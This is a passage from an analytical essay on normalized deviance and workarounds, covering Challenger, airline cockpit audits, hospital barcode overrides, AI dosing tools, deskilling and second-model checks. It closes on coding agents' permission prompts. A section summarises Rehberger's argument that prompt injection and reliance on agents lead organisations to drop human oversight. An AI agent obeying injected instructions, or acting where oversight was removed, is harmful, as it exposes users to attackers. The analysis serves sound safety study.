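If the true probability were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before Challenger and brought every crew home. For *n* = 24 the bound is about 12% per flight, meaning that 24 safe returns could not rule out a risk that high. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1.5%. Even at that rate, NASA would have had roughly a 70% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

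For 300 uneventful skipped checks, the bound is 1%. A pharmacist who signs 200 proposals a week reaches that number in a week and a half, and may well feel that he has plenty of experience. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 uneventful signatures, or 15 weeks. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take almost three years, and the maker would probably have updated the tool several times by then.

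Even these figures make his record look better than it is, because they put an upper limit only on the harm that somebody notices. If one wrong dose in ten causes noticeable harm, 300 signatures with no noticed harm are compatible with a tool that gets as many as 10% of its doses wrong.

Assuming identical, independent trials also makes a drifting practice look safer than it is. Each step toward the boundary makes the next trial riskier than the earlier ones, so the past successes came from conditions that no longer hold. Challenger's last launch, for example, took place in colder weather than usual. The pharmacist's 300 signatures are also not independent if they all concern the same version of the tool and the same ward's patients, since a single fault could affect many of them at once. They may amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

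The formula, however, uses only the count of uneventful occasions. A hospital that had tested the tool on 10,000 old cases with known answers could trust it much further. NASA also had better evidence than the count, and that evidence justified less trust, because the O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 flights. The wear in the Alaska Airlines screw was measurable too. Someone who skips a check often loses this kind of evidence. The pharmacist who doesn't read the proposals has no count of near misses, because he would have found them by reading.

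Dekker adds that organizations get clearer feedback on savings than on safety. An airline knows at once how much it saves by greasing a part less often, but can't easily find out how much safety it has given up. "Empirical success, in other words, is not proof of safety," he writes. He also cites the writer William Langewiesche, who reversed Murphy's law to say that everything that can go wrong usually goes right, and people then draw the wrong conclusion.

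### Rehberger's application to AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is mainly concerned with agents, AI systems that take actions as well as producing text, and with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read. In the quoted passages, he argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models don't follow instructions consistently, and that more and more systems let this output trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, he argues, vendors and organizations lower their guard or drop human oversight, and they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

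Rehberger describes over-reliance by vendors and organizations, which is broader than workarounds by operators. If a vendor removes a confirmation step from its product, the prescribed use changes, so a customer who follows the instructions isn't working around anything. A programmer who approves a coding agent's requests without reading them is closer to the pharmacist who signs without reading.

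Willison had worried about the same question for some time, asking whether anyone will care about prompt injection while there are no headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. He explains deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". Relaxing standards fits Vaughan's account, but ignoring protocols doesn't, because NASA's staff followed theirs. A company that deploys an agent could audit for ignored protocols, but the audit would find nothing wrong with a protocol that the company itself had relaxed after a quiet year.

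An attacker also makes the calculation for uneventful trials much less informative. Attackers choose when to act, and they may wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. A year without a successful attack may reflect how few people tried. Rehberger's argument is an analogy, so it can't show how far any particular company has drifted. But it suggests looking for something like the eroded O-rings in the errors and failed attacks that people catch before they cause harm.

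### Hindsight, norms and accidents that never happen

Critics of the idea of normalized deviance often argue that it relies on hindsight. After an accident, investigators can trace the series of departures from procedure that led to it, but the people involved saw only ordinary work. Dekker has written that "maintaining safety outcomes may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are". Hollnagel goes further and says that varying performance normally produces a drift to success, as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. If so, investigators are applying the word "drift" to adaptation after it has failed.

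The objection is right that nobody at the airline could have said where the boundary lay, for example that 2,550 hours was too long and 1,600 was not. But anyone who compared the old schedules could have seen beforehand that the intervals were growing and that wear checks were becoming rarer over the same years. An organization can know that it is giving up margin without knowing how much it has left, and that is enough to justify an inquiry, but not a ban.

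Another difficulty is the word "deviance", which seems to imply that the original norm was right, when often it wasn't. Designers know little at first, so they set cautious limits, and experience may show that a limit was too strict. Dekker himself describes rules and standards as products of continual negotiation, which people update as they learn how a technology behaves. If the hospital required pharmacists to read every proposal only because its lawyers were nervous in the first month, a pharmacist who stops reading may have recognized that reading every one is unnecessary.

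Vaughan's argument can hold without the presupposition. In an interview with Times Higher Education, she says the decision to launch resulted from an institutionalized process of "normalising signals of danger". If so, what matters is why the group changed its mind about the signal. A group that has tested the part, measured the wear or found the cause may have good reason to relax a norm. If its only new information is that nothing bad has happened, the formula for uneventful trials gives a rough limit on what it has learned. The original norm may have been too strict, but the group doesn't yet know that.

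The most serious objection is that much drift never ends in an accident. The safety researcher René Amalberti has described how organizations knowingly tolerate many violations. Most of these do no visible damage. Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook each developed their ideas largely from disasters. Bisbey found that researchers had gathered all their information on practical drift in response to accidents, and that direct empirical work was lacking. If nearly every workplace drifts and very few have disasters, a manager who finds drift can infer little about whether a disaster is coming.

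Defenders of this view can reply that their case doesn't require most drift to end badly. If a bypass saves a minute per use but kills a patient once in 20,000 uses, almost everyone who uses it will have a good experience with it, and the hospital should still stop it. But this reply requires an estimate of the harm, which neither drift itself nor the history of Challenger provides.

The cases for normalized deviance and adaptive capacity therefore rely on selected failures and selected successes, respectively. To find out how often departures from procedure help or harm, researchers have to observe ordinary work and record the departures before they know the outcome.

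## What observers found in cockpits and hospital wards

Airlines have kept records of this kind since the 1990s. In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer rides in the cockpit on a regular flight and notes what the crew does. Crews take part voluntarily, the records are anonymous, and the airline doesn't punish anyone for what the observer sees. The method grew out of 480 Delta Air Lines flights on which observers checked whether pilots used the teamwork skills from their training.

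If workarounds are mostly skilled adjustments, crews who depart from procedure should make no more mistakes than other crews on similar flights. If workarounds mostly use up safety margin, those crews should make more mistakes or catch fewer of them, even though nearly all their flights land safely.

### Airline cockpit audits

In *Intentionally Noncompliant*, Werfelman (2013) reported on a talk by James Klinect, chief executive of The LOSA Collaborative, which by then had more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one case of intentional non-compliance on 49% of the flights. Common cases included skipping altitude callouts, running checklists from memory, and continuing to land when the rules required the crew to abandon the approach and climb away.

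Flights without intentional non-compliance averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one instance averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. The average number of threats, such as thunderstorms or difficult instructions from air traffic control, was about the same in each group. Klinect also said that crews mismanaged about 20% of the non-compliance errors. He later clarified that "mismanaged" meant the outcome was bad, regardless of how the crew responded. A bad outcome in these audits can be as minor as another error, and is usually far short of an accident.

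His figures on unstable approaches may explain why crews keep departing from procedure. On 4% of flights, the aircraft was still at the wrong speed, sinking too fast or out of line with the runway when close to the ground. Airlines generally require crews to abandon such an approach, but only 3% of these crews did. Another 87% landed uneventfully, and 10% landed long, short or well off the centreline. A pilot who always continues will therefore have about nine ordinary landings for every poor one, and could easily conclude that the rule is too strict.

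### Cause or marker

The rise from 2.1 errors to 7.5 fits normalized deviance better than skilled adaptation, but it is only a correlation. One explanation is that non-compliance causes errors. A crew that runs a checklist from memory may forget an item, and a crew that skips an altitude callout is less likely to notice that it is about to fly past its assigned altitude. But skipped checks mainly leave more errors uncaught, and Klinect's averages count errors made, so skipped checks alone seem unlikely to more than triple the average.

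Non-compliance may instead be a sign of a weaker crew. Klinect reported that crews with poor or marginal ratings for monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors. If the same crews also skip checklists, making them read every item would end the non-compliance but might not prevent most of their other errors.

"Weaker" probably doesn't just mean less experienced. The thesis *Aircrew Standard Operating Procedures, Gospel or Guidance?* describes a survey in which 407 Indian pilots said whether they would apply a company policy in an unusual but plausible situation. Pilots with more than 5,000 hours at long-established airlines were more willing to set the policy aside than less experienced pilots at low-cost airlines. The comparison doesn't separate experience from type of airline, and answers about a hypothetical event may not show who skips callouts on an ordinary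 flight.

Errors could also lead to shortcuts. A crew that enters the wrong route before departure has to correct it, falls behind schedule, and may then rush a checklist to catch up.

Part of the correlation may come from how observers classify errors. Observers can't know a pilot's intentions, so when a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, they record a single instance of intentional non-compliance. A forgetful crew would therefore count as non-compliant, and would probably also make more unintentional errors.

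To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same pilots on flights with and without non-compliance, and record whether the non-compliance or the errors came first. Until then, an airline can reasonably treat frequent non-compliance as a warning sign, but it can't assume that enforcing the rules would reduce errors to the level seen in compliant crews.

Averages can also hide departures that individual pilots made for good reasons. In one of Klinect's examples, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots on approach. The captain told his first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and never informed the controllers. Stabilizing early is good practice, and Klinect associated it with airlines that have few unstable approaches. But controllers use assigned speeds to keep aircraft apart, so the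 captain may have increased his own safety margin by reducing another crew's. He could have avoided most of this risk by telling the controllers. In a survey, he could truthfully have said he departed from the instruction for safety.

These audits provide very little information about informal checks. Observers record non-compliance as a type of error, but a pilot who adds a cross-check that no procedure requires has made no error for them to record. Klinect's figures are therefore mostly evidence about bypasses.

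### Similar rates and opposite lessons

The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, which flies transport and tanker aircraft, uses the same kind of audit. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell analyzed 700 of the command's observations from 2019 to 2023. They found intentional non-compliance on 40% of flights, mostly involving checklists or the division of work between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. On 10% of flights, the crew mismanaged at least one instance of non-compliance.

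Klinect had warned airlines about "what a culture of noncompliance can create" and urged them to ask how far they let their pilots drift. Cord and Powell concluded that the risk was low and proposed treating non-compliance as a sign of a flawed process. Because of the audits, the command simplified checklists, improved aircraft systems and changed procedures.

The command's 10% is a share of flights, while Klinect's 20% is a share of non-compliance errors. If every non-compliant flight in his archive had exactly one such error, 20% of those errors would correspond to about 10% of all flights. Some flights had more than one, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the two rates are probably similar.

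However, they measure different things. Klinect counts bad outcomes, while Cord and Powell count errors that the crew did not recognize, trap or correct, and say that these rarely led to an unsafe aircraft state. Much of their 10% might therefore not count as mismanaged in Klinect's archive. Their definition is also hard to apply to deliberate acts, because a crew that means to skip a checklist item will seldom go back and correct the omission. Taken literally, it covers nearly all non-compliance, but they found mismanaged instances on only a quarter of the non-compliant flights, so the observers must have used a narrower test.

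Both lessons could be right, since a checklist may be needlessly complicated and a crew may still be taking a risk by skipping it. The command's changes would better support its interpretation if non-compliance or errors had fallen afterwards, but Cord and Powell don't report whether they did. They also don't compare unintentional errors on compliant and non-compliant flights, the comparison behind Klinect's concern.

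### Pilots' own accounts

Observers see what a crew does but often have to guess why. For their bachelor's thesis, *When Not Following Procedures Is a Safer Way*, Ankersø and Nielsen (2025) surveyed 39 European commercial pilots about why they depart from standard procedures. Nearly 43% (about 17 pilots) said they had done so occasionally or frequently in the past year, and 29% of those (about five) gave safety as the main reason. Even if the 39 were a random sample, the true share citing safety could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 56%. The survey shows that some pilots believe they depart from procedure for safety, but not how many do or whether they are right.

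The 43% is close to Klinect's 49%, but it is a share of pilots over a year, not of flights. Many pilots fly hundreds of flights a year. If half of all flights include non-compliance, more than 43% of pilots should report it, unless a minority fail to comply on almost every flight. Ankersø and Nielsen suspect that pilots underreport because they fear reprisals or because successful departures from procedure have come to seem normal.

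For *Dark knights*, Steen, Norman and colleagues (2024) held focus groups about a European airline that leases out aircraft with their crews. Its pilots must keep adapting to other airlines' procedures, often under pressure to leave on time. The groups lasted about two hours each and included nine pilots, three members of the airline's safety department and six people from the national aviation authority.

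The pilots had developed personal systems for coping with the changes. One kept a homemade set of standard procedures in a black notebook. A member of the safety department worried that if 50 captains each had their own procedures, first officers would be confused about which ones applied. First officers in the pilots' group confirmed that they adjusted to each captain's practices.

The pilots saw their workarounds as necessary to get the job done, while the safety department tended to see them as cutting corners, even if with good intentions. People at the aviation authority emphasized that pilots should be able to refuse a flight before they reach their limits. Steen and colleagues point out that each of these views leaves the responsibility with the pilots.

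The participants also described drawbacks that flight records might not show. One pilot said that when crews solve a problem themselves, the people who should fix it never learn about it. A safety department member suggested that a captain who would otherwise have the aircraft examined might find a legal way to fly with a defect, to avoid the compensation that airlines in the European Union owe for delays. A participant from the authority said that fatigue can seem overwhelming the first couple of times and then become a normal working condition. This resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, though here the warning sign is the pilot's own exhaustion.

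The study covered one airline with an unusually demanding business, so it can't show how common these problems are. The researchers were also looking for a "dark" side of resilience, and one of their four main questions was whether crews take on too much. The study is more useful for explaining how an adaptation can work on a given flight and still hide a problem from the organization.

### Barcode scanning in hospitals

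Hospital researchers can compare each dose with its order, so they can check more directly whether a workaround is associated with an error. Many have studied barcode systems for giving medication. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns the nurse if either doesn't match the order. The nurse can override the warning, or give the drug without a successful scan, and record a reason.

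For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at five US hospitals, attended meetings and analyzed records. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their own belt rings to scan them away from the bedside. In a month of records from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patient identifications.

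Nurses recorded unspecified scanning failures or missing or unreadable barcodes as the reason for over 90% of the medication overrides. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. A few nurses may have blamed the scanner when they were in a hurry. Still, Koppel and colleagues directly observed causes that included dead batteries, carts too large for patients' rooms and wristbands that patients had chewed.

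The override rate doesn't include one of the more worrying workarounds. A nurse who scans a copied barcode on a doorjamb doesn't need an override, so the record looks as if she had checked the patient's wristband. A pharmacist who signs an AI tool's proposals without reading them similarly records a check that didn't happen.

The same hospitals also had evidence that the checks were useful. In one year, nurses apparently changed course in response to 23,828 mismatch warnings, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. If skipped scans are similar to the others, about one in 250 would have made the nurse change something. A nurse who skipped scans would therefore probably give many doses before anything went noticeably wrong. However, Koppel and colleagues did not measure medication errors or harm to patients, and they say that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous.

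van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, did measure errors. They observed 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals and found workarounds in 66% of them. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were about three times as high with a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). This doesn't mean that errors were three times as common. If 10% of doses without a workaround involved an error, for example, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply about 25% with one.

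This is the most direct hospital test of the two readings, and it favours normalized deviance. The observations were disguised, according to the follow-up study *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, so nurses had less reason than audited pilots to behave better than usual.

But 78% of the errors were missed doses. A scan mainly confirms that the nurse has the right drug and patient, and it is less clear how skipping it would make her forget a dose. A rushed medication round could cause both the skipped scans and the missed doses. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the follow-up study linked workarounds to the timing of rounds, the type of drug, how patients receive it, and the number of patients per nurse. A hospital that enforced scanning without addressing the workload might therefore still have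 many missed doses. In other cases the nurse couldn't scan because the patient had no wristband.

The wider nursing research contains few measurements of this kind. Of the 58 studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed in 2013, one found that nurses who didn't check a patient's identity were significantly more likely to make an error with intravenous medication. None measured a benefit to patient safety. The reviewers listed 21 studies that emphasized negative effects and six that emphasized positive ones, but most of these proposed effects without measuring them. In one of these, registered nurses and assistant nurses had no formal handover, so nurses asked whoever had last cared for a patient about the risk of a fall. This may well have prevented falls, but so few researchers have tried to measure a benefit that the lack of a measured one is weak evidence either way.

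### Nurses' reasons

For *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and colleagues spent all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals. They mapped the steps each hospital prescribed for giving medication, compared them with what nurses did, and asked the nurses about the differences. The 113 participants included seven staff who had helped introduce the electronic medication systems.

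Nurses said workarounds were necessary for good care and a sign of expertise, but also called them "dodgy" and "naughty". Some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely observed. Nurses feared the hospital would tacitly expect them to break a rule and then fail to support them if a patient came to harm.

The design of the software affected how nurses felt about late doses. In one hospital, a warning about overdue medication appeared beside the patient's name, where colleagues could see it and work out who was responsible, and nurses described it as a sign of personal failure. In the other hospital, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses generally treated it as a reminder. The second hospital also shared patients among a team of nurses, so the display may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also observed a workaround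 in which nurses marked a late dose as "delayed", which removed the warning although the patient still hadn't had the medication.

Workarounds also depended on local custom, and nurses who moved between wards said they followed the practices of whichever ward they were on. Some wards had a reputation for following policy strictly. Participants said nurses on one of these wards often worked through breaks and stayed late because they avoided workarounds. Their compliance depended partly on their own time, so the hospital might not have been able to count on it during a busier week.

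A workaround on these wards could remove one check and add another. Nurses were supposed to take the computer to the bedside, but when a patient was in isolation with a resistant infection, they often left it at the door to avoid spreading bacteria. They knew this made a medication error more likely, so some labelled the medication cups with the patient's details, while others took a printed record into the room and threw it away there. Sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read the record aloud while the nurse gave the drugs.

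A LOSA-style observer would probably record the nurses' workaround as non-compliance, while an advocate of Safety-II might call it resilience. Whether it was safer than following the procedure depends on how many infections it prevented and how many medication errors the substitute checks missed. Debono and colleagues recorded why the nurses used the workaround and how they felt about it, but did not measure either number.

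## How an AI tool changes what a workaround does

A nurse knows at once when a scanner can't read a wristband, but a pharmacist usually has no such sign when an AI tool gives a wrong dose, because it comes in the same format as a right one. Barcode systems also tend to fail in the same ways from month to month, with flat batteries and covered labels, whereas an AI tool's errors can change while the work around it stays the same. A workaround that protects patients at first may therefore do little for them a few months later.

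### Errors that look like correct work

In September 2025, a California appeal court imposed a $10,000 penalty in *Noland v. Land of the Free* on a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to enhance his briefs. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fake, and some of the cases did not exist. A fake quotation can sound as much like a judge as a real one, so somebody had to look up the cases, since reading the brief carefully might not have exposed the fakes.

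Feedback also came late. The opposing lawyers had good reason to look for faults in the brief, but they apparently learned of the fakes only when the court ordered the lawyer who filed it to explain himself. The court found the appeal frivolous but declined to award them legal fees, and remarked that they had not alerted it to the fakes.

Errors were common in that brief. When they are rare, someone can check a tool's outputs for a while without finding one. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a person who checks 50 outputs without missing any errors still has about a 36% chance of finding none. A clean record like this sets only a loose upper limit on how often the tool fails.

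A plausible error may also influence the person checking it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment in which physicians interpreted chest X-rays after receiving diagnostic advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A pharmacist who recalculates doses therefore has a reason to do so before looking at the tool's answer.

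In medicine, an error may produce no feedback. If a doctor and an AI tool both overlook a growth in a patient's bowel, the report will describe a healthy bowel. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 article, calls for ways to report AI errors such as missed growths without adding much to doctors' workload. Such reporting would help with errors that somebody eventually notices.

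### A habit that an update makes worse than the rule

An invented example shows how much can depend on what a tool's errors look like. A third pharmacist at the hospital has 1,000 proposed doses to sign, of which 20 are wrong. The procedure requires her to read them all. Anyone would be tired by the end of such a list, and a pharmacist who follows the rule catches only 15% of the errors, or three, so 17 wrong doses reach the wards.

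Instead, she glances down the list, picks out the 100 proposals that look odd for the patient's age and weight, and reads only those, closely and with the record open. The tool's errors are often absurd, so 12 of the 20 are among those 100. She catches 80% of these, or about ten, and about ten wrong doses reach the wards. If a close reading takes ten times as long as a tired one, she spends no more time than she would have spent following the rule.

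Her habit bypasses the procedure because she leaves 900 proposals unread, but it also includes a closer check than the procedure requires. On these figures, patients are safer with her habit than with the rule.

Then the maker updates the tool. The new version keeps every proposal within the usual range for the patient's age and weight, so its errors now look like ordinary doses. It still gets 20 in 1,000 wrong, but only about two of those errors fall into her 100, by chance. On average, she catches 1.6 errors and about 18 go uncaught.

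| Way of checking 1,000 proposals | Proposals read | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required reading of everything, while tired | 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Close reading of the odd-looking tenth, before the update | 100 | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Close reading of the odd-looking tenth, after the update | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 18.4 |

The operator is as careful as before and follows the same habit, but the habit used to be better than following the rule and is now worse. This differs from the drift that Rasmussen and Snook described, in which people's practice changes, because here it was the danger that changed.

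The catch rate in the table, the share of the tool's errors that a check detects, is the share of errors that fall within what she reads multiplied by the share of those that she notices. Before the update it was 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%. Afterwards it was 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. Her habit catches more errors than the required reading as long as its catch rate is above 15%. Because she notices 80% of the errors she reads, at least four of the 20 errors have to look odd for that to be true. The number that look odd could therefore fall from 12 to four, and her habit would still catch more than following the rule.

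The comparison also depends on how many errors pharmacists miss when they read everything, as required. If a pharmacist with a shorter list read everything and caught half the errors, about ten would get through, and the habit would have had no advantage even before the update. Nobody at the hospital is likely to know the catch rate for either the habit or the required reading unless someone has tested the pharmacists on proposals with known errors.

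A more accurate tool might not help. Suppose the update had reduced the errors from 20 to 15 but made all of them look ordinary. The 100 proposals she checks would contain 1.5 errors, she would catch 1.2, and nearly 14 would escape, compared with about ten before. The maker could truthfully report a quarter fewer errors even though more wrong doses reached patients. The update would have had to cut the errors to about 11 to leave patients no worse off.

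She is unlikely to notice any of this from her own work. She used to find about ten errors in each 1,000 proposals and now finds one or two, so she will probably think, mistakenly, that the tool has improved. If the hospital counts wrong doses on the wards, it will see them rise from about ten to about 18 and may wrongly conclude that the tool has got worse or that she has become careless.

### How a successful workaround hides a defect

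The ward figures would have misled the hospital before the update too. As long as she caught about half the tool's errors and told nobody, the tool appeared to make about half as many errors as it did. Md Shafiqur Rahman Jabin, who studies patient safety, treats this effect as a general feature of health software in two papers published in May 2026.

*Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) describes four processes that shape a digital health risk. The risk emerges when software doesn't fit the work around it. It stays concealed partly because users can't see how the software reaches its results, and partly because staff compensate with workarounds and informal checks. It spreads to other patients through shared systems. Recovery depends on how well the organization detects problems and acts on them. These processes reinforce one another, because staff who can't get a problem fixed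 develop more workarounds, which hide the problem further.

Jabin (2026) writes in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* that "successful adaptation can conceal underlying weaknesses in the system". Incident reporting adds to the concealment because hospitals designed it for distinct events with recognizable harm. When someone corrects a dose, no such event occurs, so managers may take the lack of reports as evidence that the software is safe.

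Both papers are theoretical. The first draws on incident reports, including some that Jabin analyzed in earlier studies, but presents no new data set, and the second is an argument from existing literature. Because they have the same author, they don't independently support each other. Incident reports tend to capture workarounds that have stopped working, so they can illustrate how a workaround hid a defect but can't show how often this happens. Jabin acknowledges that some faults are immediately obvious, such as selecting the wrong patient.

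The copied barcodes on hospital doorjambs and the airline pilots' unreported fixes do lend the idea some support, but neither involved an AI tool.

There is less evidence on updates. Jabin argues that software updates and configuration changes can introduce hazards that staff have no means of detecting, and that a safety assessment may not hold over time. He doesn't describe an AI tool whose errors changed in this way, so the reversal in the pharmacist's case remains a possibility inferred from how such tools work. Liu and colleagues point out that users who meet an unfamiliar output have to decide whether it is a useful novelty, a limitation of the model or a sign that the task has changed. An unannounced update makes that judgement harder, and if it makes errors look familiar, users have no reason to question them.

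Jabin still approves of Safety-II and wants organizations to treat workarounds as signs of weakness in the system rather than nuisances to eliminate. If he is right, the hospital benefits from learning about the third pharmacist's habit even if it decides to stop it, because the proposals she picks out show where the tool goes wrong.

### A second model as an informal check

Some people check an AI tool's output with another AI tool. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, writes that the lawyer in *Noland* worked on his brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but fake quotations still reached the court. Mixon concludes that AI tools cannot verify AI output.

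One case can't establish that much. The three models may have shared ChatGPT's errors, but they may also have had no access to the text of the cases, or the lawyer may have asked them about the brief's style and not its quotations. The lawyer's own failure was clearer. TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors, quotes the court's finding that "counsel did not read the cases he cited", although lawyers have a basic duty to do so. He skipped this required check but added an informal one, which may well have made the omission feel safe.

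*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard the rate was about 60%, according to *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026). If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Some of the excess may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, and the measure doesn't separate this effect from faults the models share.

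Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a user can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

Suppose the hospital has another model calculate every dose independently, and a pharmacist correctly resolves each disagreement. The dosing tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000. If the other model were also wrong 2% of the time, but its errors were unrelated to the tool's, it would get fewer than one of those 20 cases wrong on average. Almost every error would therefore appear as a disagreement.

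However, cases that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If the other model got ten of the 20 wrong and gave the same wrong dose in 60% of those, the two models would agree on six errors. The figure of ten is invented, and doses are not multiple-choice answers, but the example shows why agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. The second model can still be useful, since it would expose 14 of the 20 errors, more than the pharmacist caught at her best.

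Using a different model for the review seems to make it somewhat more likely to find new problems. *When Does a Second Model Help* measured the overlap between the problems found in two reviews, as a share of all the problems that either review found. The overlap was 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and between 37% and 46% when different models did them. But the paper presents this comparison as a description, not as a test of whether the models' errors are correlated, and the figures leave out any error that every model overlooked.

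### When the checker's skill fades

Most informal checks depend on a person's ability to do at least part of the tool's job. A pharmacist who recalculates doses by hand gets regular practice, but one who only looks over the tool's proposals may slowly lose the ability to recognize a wrong dose. The most discussed evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

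Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. Using past records, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

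Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for differences such as the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, but there were so few that the study could have missed a substantial rise or fall.

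The two periods differed in more than the doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Their caseload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good three months. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation and found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

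In a secondary result from the study's later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the tool on, which is also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors who had already become worse at working without it. But the rates with and without the tool would also both be expected to fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas. After adjustment, the difference between the original rate and the rate with AI was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

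*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors' rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, though the estimate for this group is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment the last figure was not significantly different from the first.

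In another study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the tool. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask a loss of skill.

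The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it before the final measurement. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear once the tool is gone. That would not help the hospital, whose pharmacists use the dosing tool every day. Their situation is closer to the Polish doctors', though neither study measured how well people detect the tool's own errors while using it.

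Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming interpretation of the Polish study in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their view, when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, a shift the letter calls "skill reallocation". A doctor might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled periods of work with the tool switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish researchers wrote that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive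 conclusions.

For the third pharmacist, even a loss of skill like the one in the Polish result would be a smaller problem than the update. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a relative decline of about a fifth. If her ability to spot an error on close reading fell by the same proportion, from 80% to about 63%, she would catch between seven and eight errors with the old version of the tool instead of nearly ten. About 12 would escape, still fewer than the 17 under the required reading. The update made her habit worse than the rule without any loss of skill. With the old version, her skill would have to fall to 25% before the habit did no better than the rule.

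## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Before acting, they commonly show a permission prompt asking the user to approve the action. Anthropic, an AI company, has commissioned a test of how these agents' users handle proposals with known errors. Nobody had tested the hospital's pharmacists in this way. Anthropic has also published figures on how users get round the prompts. It sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and has an interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe, so its figures need comparing with independent studies.

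### What the prompts were for

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code could originally read files by default but had to ask permission before changing a file or running a command, except for a few harmless commands.

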